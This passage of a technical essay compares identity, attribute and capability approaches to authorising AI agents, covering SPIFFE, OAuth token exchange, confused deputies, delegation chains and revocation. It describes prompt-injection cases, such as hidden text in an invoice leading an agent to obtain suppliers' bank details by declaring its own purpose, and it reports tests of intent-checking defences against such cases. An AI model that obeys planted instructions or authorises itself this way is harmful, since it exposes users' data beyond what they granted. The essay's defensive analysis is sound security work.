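The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and its usual implementation is SPIRE. An administrator first registers a kind of workload, for example "any program that runs from the approved invoice-checker image". When a program starts and requests an identity, SPIRE checks facts it can observe from outside the program, such as which image the program came from. If these match the registration, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential in the registered workload's name and renews it while the program runs. One registration can cover any number of copies.

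A SPIFFE credential mainly proves a name. Further attributes, such as the task and the person it is for, usually go in a separate signed token. For helper 2, the combined facts might be:

```
workload:  invoice-checker
task:      invoice-check
for:       Alice
expires:   10:08
```

The file store checks the signatures and applies its rule to these values. It needs no account or directory record for helper 2, so nobody has to delete one afterwards. A signature proves only who issued the values, so they may still be false. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attribute-based decision may depend on facts produced by the model it is supposed to control.

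This approach has some support from practice. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production together with OAuth and WIMSE, a newer standard for workloads that span several systems. It fairly describes this as one of the first real-world confirmations that the approach works, though one company's deployment is little evidence of costs or failures elsewhere. *Five Primitives*, which criticises staff directories and several other existing controls, finds that workload identity fits agents "far better" and builds its own system on it.

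Many companies don't do this yet. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, and that not everyone who runs short-lived agents realises that their credentials should be short-lived too. This suggests that the complaint about leftover credentials describes common practice. But a capability without an expiry date would be just as dangerous to leave in a log, and the post names SPIFFE and OAuth as existing standards to build on. The fault is therefore in how companies deploy agents, not in attribute-based decisions themselves.

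Silverlock's task templates deal with the number of policies. A person defines a template once, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel", and the system fills in the details each time the task runs. The number of policies then depends on how many kinds of task there are. At launch, the system also compares the template with what the user and the agent service may do:

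run's permissions ⊆ template ∩ user's permissions ∩ agent service's permissions

The owner of each resource can reduce these permissions further. An invoice-checking template that Bob starts can't read Alice's invoices, because Bob can't read them himself.

Templates work only if tasks repeat, and Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that automatic ones do. They grouped recurring automatic tasks by the work involved and found that 88.3 per cent were in groups that typically ran again within 30 minutes. One template could serve such a group for months. People start about 64 per cent of all tasks, and these vary more in size and timing. If someone asks an agent for something new each time, the requests may fit no template, or only one too broad to be a useful limit.

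### When attributes turn into a capability

The credential above lets helper 2 read any invoice that the rule allows to invoice checkers. To limit it to its own batch, the launcher has to add two lines:

```
may read:  invoices 5, 6, 7, 8
from:      Alice's invoice folder
```

The file store can then follow a very short rule, allowing whatever the credential lists if the signature is genuine and the credential hasn't expired. The credential now names particular resources and carries permission to use them, which is most of what defines a capability. Karp and colleagues recommended almost this arrangement in 2009. Defenders of ABAC can call "may read" one more attribute, but then the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

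The remaining differences affect revocation and delegation. Suppose the company adds a rule at 10:05 forbidding agents to read invoice 7. If the file store still evaluates policy for every request, helper 2 loses access at once. If it checks only the credential, helper 2 keeps access until 10:08. Now suppose helper 2 needs to pass access to invoices 5 and 6 to a helper of its own. With a macaroon or a signed chain, it can do so by itself. With a launch credential, it has to ask the launcher for a new one, and the launcher has to be running and approve the request.

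The credential also doesn't cover needs that appear after a task starts. When helper 2 comes across purchase order 31, which isn't on its list, Silverlock's design refuses the request, and it never widens a task that is already running. A person may later use records of what failed to change the template, or start a new task with broader permissions. This is safe, but because the system sets a limit at the start instead of working out least privilege during the run, it will block some legitimate work. How often that would happen in real use is unknown, and Silverlock gives no figures.

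The argument about numbers therefore holds against plans to have people maintain an account or list entry for every agent. It mostly fails against roles and attributes, because one registration and one rule can cover any number of runs. Short lives rule out attribute sources that take a minute to update, and they move the important decisions to launch, where good attribute-based and capability designs issue similar credentials. The claim about unpredictable needs also holds, but such needs are a problem for every model. Capabilities have one advantage here, because an agent that already has access to the purchase order could pass that access to helper 2 within the 30 seconds that helper 2 exists, without waiting for an administrator or a launcher.

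## Can the attributes of an agent's task be known and trusted?

Helper 2's signed credential, issued at launch, lists its task as "invoice-check". If the launcher copied that task from a model's output, the file store will apply a correct policy to a task label that nobody has checked.

A clerk's attributes mostly come from the personnel department, which has good reason to know them. A useful policy for agents also needs facts about the task, and some of these facts have no obvious source.

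### Who can vouch for each attribute

| Attribute | Who can vouch for it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | the launcher | one owner may have many agents doing different jobs |
| **Software version** | the platform that runs the program | the right program may still make a bad request |
| **Time and network** | a clock and a gateway | very little |
| **Data sensitivity** | whoever labelled the file | the label may be wrong or missing |
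| **Recipient** | the mail service, for the address only | the address may not be the one the user meant |
| **Purpose** | the user, if someone interprets the request correctly | the interpretation may be wrong |
| **Influence of untrusted text** | a system that tracks where data came from | a model mixes everything it reads |

A component outside the agent can check the first three. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives each agent a record that lists its owner and tools. The record also contains a hash of the agent's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the agent. It includes a registered purpose too, which the operator vouches for at deployment and the model cannot influence.

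A registered purpose works well for an agent with one job. But *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough* (Banerjee, 2026), a consultant's article for the Cloud Security Alliance, describes companies that use a single agent identity for eight workflows with very different risks. The decision point can't identify which workflow is running from a registered purpose broad enough to cover all eight.

The intended recipient is hard to establish, even though the tool call contains an address. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a summary "to my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trustworthy and the address is genuine, but the user never asked to send the summary to the legal team.

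They built 50 test cases of this kind, in which a wrong value comes from a trusted source. A check on where each value came from let all 50 through. Adding a check against what the user had authorised stopped all 50 and still allowed 50 legitimate tasks. However, they gave the system a correct statement of what each user had authorised and a handmade directory linking phrases like "my manager" to addresses. The result shows that knowing the user's intent is useful, but a real system would first have to determine that intent.

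It would also have to know which arguments determine where a call goes or what it affects. For unfamiliar tools, the researchers' software had to guess which arguments these were, and it missed 25.9 per cent of them.

### When the model supplies its own purpose

Suppose Alice's company lets an agent read suppliers' bank details if its purpose is "payment-check", and the agent's model fills in the purpose on each call. Invoice 9 contains a hidden instruction to verify the supplier's bank details before writing the summary. The model requests the details, gives its purpose as "payment-check", and gets them. The policy was reasonable and the decision point followed it, but the agent helped authorise itself by supplying the purpose.

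The company could refuse to accept purposes from the model. But if it has no other source, the attribute is missing, the rule never applies, and real payment checks fail too. Surapani and colleagues write in their review that when nothing reliable supplies a task's purpose, an attribute-based decision will either refuse too much or depend on "attributes produced by the very model it governs".

A system that denies too much can block many legitimate requests. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, agents had to connect to outside services, and the system blocked any address it couldn't match to the user's request. It stopped all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. When the system asked the user about unclear cases, it allowed 28, but the test assumed that the user always answers correctly.

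The circularity goes away if the purpose comes from a source other than the acting model. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies two ways to do this: people can state what they want through policies, approvals and settings, or another language model can infer it. Since people can't list every permission in advance, most systems will probably need some inference.

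### Agreeing on what an attribute means

Even a correct attribute is useless to an organisation that understands it differently. The thirteen attributes that the US Department of Defense settled on after long negotiation were mostly facts like names and email addresses, which are about as easy to define as attributes get. Karp and colleagues expected agreement with coalition partners to be harder. (This is a single case, and it comes from people arguing for a different model.)

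Purposes are much harder to define. Suppose a supplier's file store receives a request with the attribute "task = invoice-check". Alice's company may think this lets her agent open the matching purchase order, while the supplier thinks it covers only the invoice. Verifying the signature doesn't resolve this disagreement. Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary for task purposes that services could enforce.

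Under Karp and colleagues' proposal, the supplier would instead grant Alice's company permission to read certain files, and the company would decide which of its employees and agents get a share of that permission. The supplier then needs to understand only its own files and operations. This reduces the need for agreement but doesn't remove it. Karp and colleagues allow a grant to include attributes such as citizenship, and they accept that these still need a shared meaning. They think agreement may be easier because the attributes have a limited use. A condition like "for invoice checking only" would also need a shared meaning.

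### One changed attribute

Attributes can also cause trouble inside a single company, because several rules may depend on the same one. Suppose the company has these four rules:

1. Finance agents may read purchase orders.
2. Finance agents may read suppliers' bank details.
3. Any agent may send email.
4. Shared-services agents may not email anyone outside the company.

The invoice-checking agents belong to the "shared-services" department. An administrator wants them to read purchase orders, notices that rule 1 already lets finance agents do this, and changes their department to "finance".

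| Request | Department = shared-services | Department = finance |
|---|---|---|
| **Read a purchase order** | deny | allow |
| **Read bank details** | deny | allow |
| **Email a colleague** | allow | allow |
| **Email an outside address** | deny | allow |

The administrator wanted only the first change. Nobody edited a rule, but the agents can now also read bank details and send them outside the company. The ability to send them outside is especially easy to miss, because the agents gained it when a prohibition stopped applying.

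If the agents have started to use another permission that depends on "finance", moving them back to "shared-services" later will remove that permission too. Such side effects make it hard to work out which change in attributes will produce a desired change in rights, which Karp and colleagues list as a difficulty with revocation under ABAC.

Policy analysis tools can reveal these effects if the administrator asks which requests would get a different answer if the department changed and the rules stayed the same. A comparison of the old and new policies, like the one Cedar offers, would find no difference here because the policies are identical. A solver should be able to find the affected requests, but someone has to run it whenever an attribute changes, and the person editing a directory may have nothing to do with policy. For agents launched from templates, a company could run the analysis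 each time someone edits a template, which is far more practical than checking every agent.

### Inferring and checking intent

Several recent designs try to get the purpose from a better source than the acting agent. Banerjee calls this approach intent-based access control. The agent declares its task in a signed, short-lived certificate, and the system checks whether the agent's behaviour fits that task and whether each permission it requests is narrow enough. Banerjee supports the approach with anecdotes but no measurements. In one anecdote, a retailer's agent caused a serious accounting failure by combining two permissions it legitimately held. Signing a declaration also doesn't make it true.

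Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, distinguish three meanings of "intent". Expressed intent is what the user wrote, inferred intent is a model's interpretation of it, and authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow. Their system derives a short-lived certificate from the user's own message and ignores attachments, web pages and tool results. The certificate can only narrow access:

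permissions for this request ⊆ permissions the agent already had

A wrong interpretation therefore can't give the agent new permissions, but it can leave the agent with more than the user asked for. This happened often in the tests. Three models identified the general kind of request, such as "read" or "delete", in 73 to 85 per cent of 55 tasks, but got the exact limits on resources right in only 18 to 58 per cent. If a user asks for a new entry of $23.50, for example, a model may correctly infer "create" but leave out the amount, so an entry of $2,350 looks acceptable.

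In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the full system accepted 40 unsafe drafts for human review but carried out no unsafe actions. This result is less reassuring because none of the 108 trials with ordinary requests ran to completion without review, and only 36 of them produced a usable draft.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) leaves the final decision to fixed attribute-based rules and uses a language model only to fill in five attributes. These are whether the user wants an action at all, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the tool call's arguments. Each attribute has two to four possible values, which makes 96 combinations, so an auditor can inspect the decision for every one.

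With one of the models tested, injected instructions succeeded in 26.5 per cent of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit. MetaPermit also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 62 to 50 per cent. The researchers then gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls, with added text that revealed the rules and asked for favourable attribute values. The text changed the risk attribute to a favourable value in 16.8 per cent of the calls, but MetaPermit still refused all 95.

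The inferred attributes were also unstable. Ma and colleagues ran 50 requests 20 times each with identical inputs. All five attributes stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6 per cent of the requests. The final decision stayed the same for 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when they asked the model directly to allow or deny the request. The policy always gives the same decision for the same attributes, so the decisions varied because the attributes did. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that MetaPermit can't verify that the attributes are correct.

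In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a stated intent as a claim that needs evidence. Their planning model has no tools. For each step, it submits a goal and a word-for-word quotation from the user, and ordinary code checks that the user wrote those words. A smaller model then decides how much of the goal the user authorised and writes the tool call.

This helped when the planner added work that nobody had asked for. The smaller model could do the authorised part and skip the rest, so it completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for a reviewer that could only approve or refuse whole commands. But the design did not reduce unauthorised actions. On 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up storage, unauthorised actions occurred in 10 runs, the same number as with a reviewer that saw only the command and the user's words.

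The main difficulty was ambiguity. Even with the benchmark's terms clarified, 40 to 49 per cent of the runs that changed anything acted on a wrong target, whichever design they used. For example, a user might ask to remove a batch of jobs without making clear which ones. The quotation is genuine, but the smaller model isn't given the list of jobs, so it can't check whether the planner picked the right ones. These tests did not include attackers.

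A checker that reads the files and tool results can work out what the user was referring to, but an attacker can plant text there to shape the intent it infers. Limiting the checker to the user's message avoids most such attacks, but it often can't then resolve what the message refers to. The user's message can also contain planted text, for example if Alice pastes a supplier's email into it.

Comparing the agent's stated reason with independent measurements partly solves this problem. In He and Yu's *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), the system refuses an agent's request to shut down a server for high processor use if monitoring shows a load of 15 per cent. Fixed policies blocked 93 per cent of 2,500 simulated unsafe requests, and this kind of consistency check blocked the rest. The check works only for reasons that a system can measure, so it can't confirm that Alice wants her supplier's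 bank details verified. An attacker can also choose a reason that happens to be true.

### Who writes the capability?

A file store can honour a capability for invoice 7 without any information about the helper's purpose. But someone had to consider that purpose earlier, when deciding that the helper should get only invoices 5 to 8. If Alice selects the files herself, the person who knows the purpose has made the decision. If a model turns her request into capabilities, it has to infer her intent much as an attribute-based system would. A narrow capability also needs exact limits on resources, and the models in Zhu and Wang's tests were worst at setting those.

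*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system meant to make this step safer. A model proposes a short-lived capability, and a fixed program checks where the value in each field came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named GitHub repository. Text from the PDFs may appear in the report, but only the user's request can supply the repository's name. Hidden text in a PDF therefore can't redirect the report to an attacker's repository.

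IntentCap accepted no unsafe actions in 3,746 events replayed from existing benchmarks. When the researchers treated all its sources as equally trustworthy, it accepted 94 per cent of the events it should have refused. So a capability system also depends on knowing where its facts came from, but at an earlier stage. The researchers have not yet tested attacks designed to produce wrong source labels or faulty capabilities.

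If the launcher fixes helper 2's access before any agent opens an invoice, hidden text in invoice 9 can't influence that decision. Attributes fixed at launch give the same protection. Both approaches lose this protection once the helper needs access to something new. When helper 2 requests a capability to read purchase order 31, the main agent's model has to evaluate a reason that comes from the text of an invoice.

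## What happens when an agent acts for someone else or hands work to another agent?

Suppose the main agent agrees that helper 2 should see purchase order 31. The resulting request to the file store involves Alice, the main agent and the helper. Each may have different permissions, so the file store has to determine whose permissions apply.

What happens depends partly on who the agent appears to be. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates Alice, its requests look the same to the file store as hers. If Alice delegates to the agent, it keeps its own identity and acts as her representative. Neither arrangement determines how much the agent may do. An agent that impersonates Alice might have a token that only reads invoices, and an agent she delegates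 to might have every permission she has.

Impersonation seems to be common. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes private equity firms whose AI assistants research mergers while logged in to email and SharePoint as a partner, and insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs record the agents' actions as the partner's or adjuster's.

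People often resort to impersonation because delegation is awkward. Karp and colleagues give the example of Alice asking Bob to monitor one document on SharePoint. She has to ask Carol, the owner, to give Bob access, and the log then shows that Carol granted it but not that Alice requested it. If Carol is away, Alice can forward copies to Bob or give him her password, which gives him all of her access. Requiring Carol's approval therefore makes the sharing less visible without preventing it.

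### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Giving a program its own identity makes the logs clearer, but it creates another problem. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
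2. Tymshare's staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. The compiler needed permission to write there. The staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
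5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had some authority from its licence and some from the user who ran it, but no way to specify which to use.

A stricter check of the compiler's identity would have changed nothing, because it was the real compiler and it had the licence. Hardy also considered having the compiler check the file name. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put output there, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the compiler's code. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

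Limiting the licence to STAT would have saved the bills. But a user could then name STAT as the output file and destroy the statistics, and the operating system would have no way to tell this from normal use:

| Why the compiler writes | What the operating system checks | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **To save its own statistics** | compiler, write, STAT | allow |
| **To save debugging output where the user asked** | compiler, write, STAT | deny |

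A rule based only on the requester, the operation and the file must either allow both requests or deny both. To distinguish them, the rule must also account for the party on whose behalf the compiler is writing.

Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. A request to open BILL under the user's authority would then fail. This fixed the compiler, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and permissions for things other than files worked differently. The rules for opening a file had also grown complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them out.

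With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability to write to the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler has a separate capability for STAT. It saves statistics with its own capability and debugging output with the user's. A user who has no capability for BILL can't pass one to the compiler, so the attack fails before anyone has to write a rule against it. (Hardy was by then at Key Logic, which built a capability-based operating system, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion.)

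### When one service calls another

Karp and colleagues found the same difficulty in a US Navy test of connected services. A user called the ATO Service, which called the Track Service to complete the request. The implementers chose attribute-based access control, so the Track Service's decision point had to evaluate somebody's attributes.

If the Track Service uses the ATO Service's attributes to decide access, a user can obtain anything the ATO Service is allowed to have, including things the user is not allowed to have. This makes the ATO Service a confused deputy. If the Track Service uses the user's attributes, the ATO Service can do anything there that the user is allowed to do, whether or not the user wants it. The Navy's design sent both sets of attributes, but Karp and colleagues thought this would also be wrong in many cases.

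The implementers avoided the problem by adding restrictions. In one version, the user had to trust the ATO Service completely. Users don't know how the Track Service works, so they also had to trust it and every service it might call. In another version, the Track Service accepted only requests that the user had signed. This stopped the ATO Service from inventing requests. However, the ATO Service could then only forward messages, and users still had to trust the Track Service to enforce the rule. Karp and colleagues considered both versions "awkward, at best" for work with coalition partners.

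In their alternative, the user sends the ATO Service a permission for particular actions at the Track Service. The ATO Service can use that permission and its own, but none of the user's other permissions.

The Navy's test didn't cover requests that refer to other services, so Karp and colleagues added an example in which Alice asks Bob's backup service to back up her data. Bob's service uses Carol's copy service, which needs a source and a destination for the copy.

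If Carol's service relies on its own permissions, the backup will normally fail, because Carol has no reason to have access to Alice's data. Worse, Alice can name a source that Carol may read but Alice may not, and the service will copy it for her. Sending Alice's and Bob's credentials with the request would make the backup work, but Carol could then use every permission that either of them has. In Deville's retelling with AI agents, Alice changes the destination to someone else's file, and her agent's broad permissions let it overwrite that file.

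When permissions travel with the request instead, each step passes on only what the next one needs:

| | Permissions passed on |
|---|---|
| **Alice to Bob** | read Alice's data |
| **Bob to Carol** | read Alice's data, write to the backup storage |

Carol's service ends up with two permissions and can complete the job. Alice can't make it read anything she isn't permitted to read, because she would first have to pass on that permission. But this protection depends on how Carol writes her service. If the service also had broad capabilities of its own and accepted plain names from customers, Alice could trick it as before.

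### Four ways to run helper 2

Suppose Alice's company offers invoice checking to all its staff. Alice uses it for her twelve invoices. Bob, who has no access to the invoice folder, asks it what invoice 7 contains. The company could give the helpers access in any of these ways:

| | What helper 2 can open for Alice | Who appears in the file store's log | Bob asks about invoice 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
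| **The user's own token** | everything Alice can open | Alice | deny |
| **One account for all helpers** | every invoice | the helpers' account | allow |
| **An exchanged token** | whatever the new token's scope covers | Alice, with helper 2 acting for her | deny, if the store checks the user's permissions |
| **An attenuated capability** | invoices 5, 6, 7 and 8 | the keys in the chain from Alice to helper 2 | deny |

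With the user's own token, a helper that works for Bob has only Bob's permissions, so it can't open the invoice. But a helper that works for Alice can also read the payroll file and send mail as her. The helpers' account keeps them out of payroll, but repeats the compiler's mistake, since they will read any invoice for anyone who asks. (A separate account for each run would avoid this, but would add many short-lived entries.)

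The capability gives the best result in every column except perhaps the log, where somebody has to match keys to people. However, the last column assumes that Bob has to supply a capability, and people usually ask agents for things in ordinary language. If a long-running agent holds capabilities from Alice and receives Bob's message about "invoice 7", it may find Alice's capability for that invoice and use it. The agent would then be a confused deputy even though every signature was valid. The company can prevent this by starting a separate agent for each user, with only that user's capabilities.

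Some agents serve several people at once, though. The OpenID Foundation group describes an agent that acts for a Slack channel whose twelve members have different permissions. The agent could use only the permissions that all twelve share, or every permission that any of them has. The group reports that current frameworks cannot represent such combinations.

Capabilities raise a similar difficulty, which Dmitri Zagidulin, quoted by Deville, calls the "patchwork problem". An agent might get permission to read from one person and permission to write from another, then combine them in a way neither person intended. Zagidulin proposes giving agents identifiers as well as capabilities.

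### What token exchange records

OAuth token exchange is the established way to delegate without capabilities. Suppose the main agent already has a token showing that it acts for Alice. To start helper 2, it does the following:

1. It sends the company's authorization server its existing token as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is working for. It also sends a token that identifies helper 2 as the "actor token", and asks for read access at the file store.
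2. The server checks both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether helper 2 may act for Alice.
3. The server issues a new token, which helper 2 presents to the file store.

The actor token is optional, but without one the result can only be impersonation. With it, the new token might look like this, slightly simplified:

```
{
  "aud":   "file-store",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "scope": "read-invoices",
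  "exp":   "10:08",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper-2",
    "act": { "sub": "main-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "sub" claim identifies the subject, Alice. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, helper 2, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor. If helper 2 started its own helper and the server continued the chain, the new token would have three levels of "act" claims.

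This gives the file store a useful history, but the standard by Jones and colleagues allows it to base access decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the security team has barred the main agent, but not its helpers, from payroll files. If the authorization server issues helper 2 a token for those files, the file store can't refuse the token just because the main agent appears in the chain.

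The authorization server sets the scope of each new token. It can narrow the scope each time, as the OpenID Foundation group recommends, but the standard doesn't require this and the nested claims don't enforce it. The file store has to trust the server to have narrowed the scope, whereas with a capability chain the store can check each step itself.

A token for two services can also grant more than its holder needs. Suppose the main agent asks for a single token to read from the file store and send through the mail service. Under the standard, this requests both permissions at both services, so the token could also let the agent read Alice's mail. Requesting a separate token for each service is safer.

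The standard includes one way to limit delegation. A token can carry a "may_act" claim, which identifies who may act for its subject, and the authorization server can refuse everyone else. This limits who can act for Alice, but not what they may do on her behalf.

Recent proposals suggest that longer delegation chains don't yet work reliably. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking a delegation path over several exchanges, and propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. Both are early drafts. Zagidulin and Caballero say an authorization server could keep the full chain, but they know of no deployment that makes that record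 available.

AAuth, the draft protocol for agents, deliberately lets an agent later in a chain have permissions that an earlier one lacked. Instead of requiring permissions to shrink at every step, it has a server that represents the user judge each step against the overall task. This makes some sense, since Hardy's compiler needed to write statistics to a file that its users had no right to change. Capability designs can meet the same need by giving the compiler its own grant, which has the advantage of keeping its authority separate from its users'.

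### A scorecard for delegation

Zagidulin and Caballero's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation compares how well existing specifications support delegation. They started from seven aspects of sharing that Marc Stiegler, a capability researcher, had identified. They dropped composability, the ability to combine permissions from several sources, because every capability system has it, and replaced it with resistance to confused deputies. They also added the ability to express policies, and moved the question of whether people can delegate without delay into a separate comparison.

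Their verdicts cover OAuth, the policy language Cedar, the capability formats zCap and UCAN, and AuthZEN, a standard format for the questions that enforcement points send to decision points:

| | OAuth | Cedar | AuthZEN | zCap | UCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes on part of a permission** | only through the server | partial | no | yes | yes |
| **Separates the agent from the party responsible for it** | yes, if clients use key pairs | yes, in its data model | partial | partial | partial |
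| **Resists confused deputies** | partial | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Expresses policies** | partial | yes, except advice | partial | partial | partial |
| **Supports chains of delegation** | partial | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Works across organisations** | yes | partial | no | yes | yes |
| **Lets someone in the chain withdraw a permission** | partial | partial | partial | yes | yes |

"Advice" means a rule such as "please don't pass this on outside the company", which the system records but doesn't enforce. None of the five specifications supports such rules.

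OAuth gets a "partial" for confused deputies because a token for a single service, used with a particular web address, behaves much like a capability. But the token itself doesn't identify the resource, and a token for several services lacks even this protection. Cedar gets a "no" because each decision uses all of the requester's permissions, even when the request originally came from someone else. The capability formats get only a "partial" for responsibility because their chains identify parties by keys, and a key doesn't show whether it belongs to an agent or to the company behind it.

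The scorecard is useful but deserves some caution, because it is a working-group draft that the Foundation's steering committee has not yet approved, and its authors favour capabilities. Zagidulin, for example, belongs to the Interop Alliance, which publishes a guide for zCap developers. The choice of criteria also affects the result. Zagidulin and Caballero rate Cedar's composability "a clear yes", so replacing that criterion with one on confused deputies changed a "yes" to a "no" in Cedar's results. But Cedar does best on the criterion they added about policies.

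Several of the "no"s also mean only that a specification has a different purpose. AuthZEN carries questions and answers between two components and was not designed to carry delegated permissions. Zagidulin and Caballero acknowledge this, but they consider its "no" for confused deputies a real weakness.

Most importantly, the scorecard rates specifications, not deployments. A zCap issued for an entire server would resist confused deputies poorly, despite the "yes" in the table. A company that issues a separate OAuth token for each tool call could do better than "partial". The scorecard contains no counts of incidents or errors under any of the five.

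### The identity side's reply

Defenders of identity-based control can reply that a policy can check more than one identity. Cedarling, a small version of Cedar's engine for browsers, phones and gateways, takes one token for the person and another for the software, and can require both to have permission. Under that rule, Cedarling denies Bob's request about invoice 7, because the helper may read the invoice but Bob may not. The same rule would have protected Tymshare's bills, because the user had no right to overwrite them.

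The rule would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, since users had no right to change STAT either. To save them, the compiler would have had to make the request in its own name alone, which is hat-switching again. This may matter little for agents like Alice's, which rarely need a permission she lacks. A bigger drawback is that the rule doesn't confine helper 2 to its own batch. Both Alice and invoice-checking agents may read invoice 9, so helper 2 may read it too, even though the main agent assigned it only invoices 5 to 8.

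A company can fix this by storing each delegation as data that its policies consult:

```
D1: Alice → main agent, read the invoice folder, until 10:15
D2: main agent → helper 2, read invoices 5–8, until 10:08, parent D1
```

A Cedar policy can then allow a read only if a valid record covers it and every parent record is still valid. Policies can also govern delegation. Zagidulin and Caballero give a Cedar rule that forbids delegating a particular permission, and no later grant can override it. The zCap and UCAN formats have no such rule, and their supporters consider one pointless. An employer may still want to prohibit delegation and keep a record of who tried to delegate.

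These records are stored in the database of whoever runs the file store, so the main agent needs permission to write there before it can start a helper, and another company has no signed document to check. Cedar also doesn't automatically confirm that D2 grants no more than D1. Someone has to run its analysis tools to compare the two sets of permissions.

Zagidulin and Caballero also object that AuthZEN's decision point can evaluate only agents it already has data about, so a company must register even short-lived agents. This objection seems too strong, because an AuthZEN request can include properties of the requester, and a signed credential issued when the agent launches can supply them.

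The identity side is strongest on responsibility. The OpenID Foundation group's top recommendation is that agents have their own identities instead of borrowed ones. It wants every log entry to record the agent, the person or organisation behind it and the grant it used. Some supporters of capabilities have moved in this direction. KYA-OS, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's design for agents that use MCP, adds identity documents to a zCap chain. It is the only capability design in the survey to get a full "yes" for responsibility.

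Whether storing delegations as data prevents confused deputies depends on what the helper sends with each request. Suppose helper 2 works for Alice under record D2 and for Bob under D3. If the policy allows any request that some record covers, Bob can ask helper 2 for invoice 7 and get it under D2. If every request has to cite the record it relies on, the file store can refuse a request made for Bob under D3. D2 then works much like an opaque capability token, whose terms the server also keeps in a table. The main difference is that only helper 2 can use D2.

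## Can capabilities be revoked, reviewed and protected from theft?

If the file store's database records helper 2's access to its four invoices, an administrator can end that access by deleting the record. But if the access is a token, the helper has its own copy and may have given others to agents nobody else knows about. Critics have long objected that nobody can revoke capabilities, stop them from leaking, or list who holds them. AI agents add a worry about theft, because a token is usually text, which agents spend their time reading and writing.

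### Taking a grant back

In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that with capabilities "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues quote this as an example of a common myth but concede that it is partly true. Once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource.

The usual answer is older than the objection. Redell showed in 1974 that the giver can hand over a go-between instead of the real thing. In JavaScript, it might look like this:

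```
function revocable(folder) {
  let target = folder;
  return {
    forwarder: {
      read(n) {
        if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
        return target.read(n);
      }
    },
    revoke() { target = null; }
  };
}
```

The main agent gives helper 2 the forwarder and keeps "revoke" for itself. The helper can read the folder through the forwarder until the main agent calls "revoke". After that, its reads fail, even though it still holds the capability. If the helper has passed the forwarder to another agent, that agent loses access at the same moment.

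Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* calls this pattern a caretaker. It works only if the folder never gives out a direct reference to itself, because a helper with one could bypass the forwarder. The forwarder also adds a step to every call, though two capability-based operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, avoid most of that overhead by storing where each forwarder leads.

In *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list discussion (Karp and Miller, 2026), Alan Karp notes that any capability system can use caretakers. Over a network, however, the forwarder is a server that has to keep running and carry every request, so most token designs rely on expiry dates, lists of revoked tokens, or both.

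The simplest way to revoke a capability is to let it expire. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes, which agents have to keep renewing. To revoke a grant, the issuer refuses the next renewal. The old token then works for up to five more minutes, or two and a half on average if the revocation comes at a random moment. An agent that makes a tool call every 200 milliseconds could make 1,500 calls in five minutes. Short-lived tokens also require many renewals, and an agent that runs for twelve hours would need 144 tokens.

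With a revocation list, the service looks up each token before accepting it. If tokens have expiry dates, the service can drop a revoked token from the list once its expiry date has passed. This is one benefit of zCap's rule that every delegated capability must have an expiry date.

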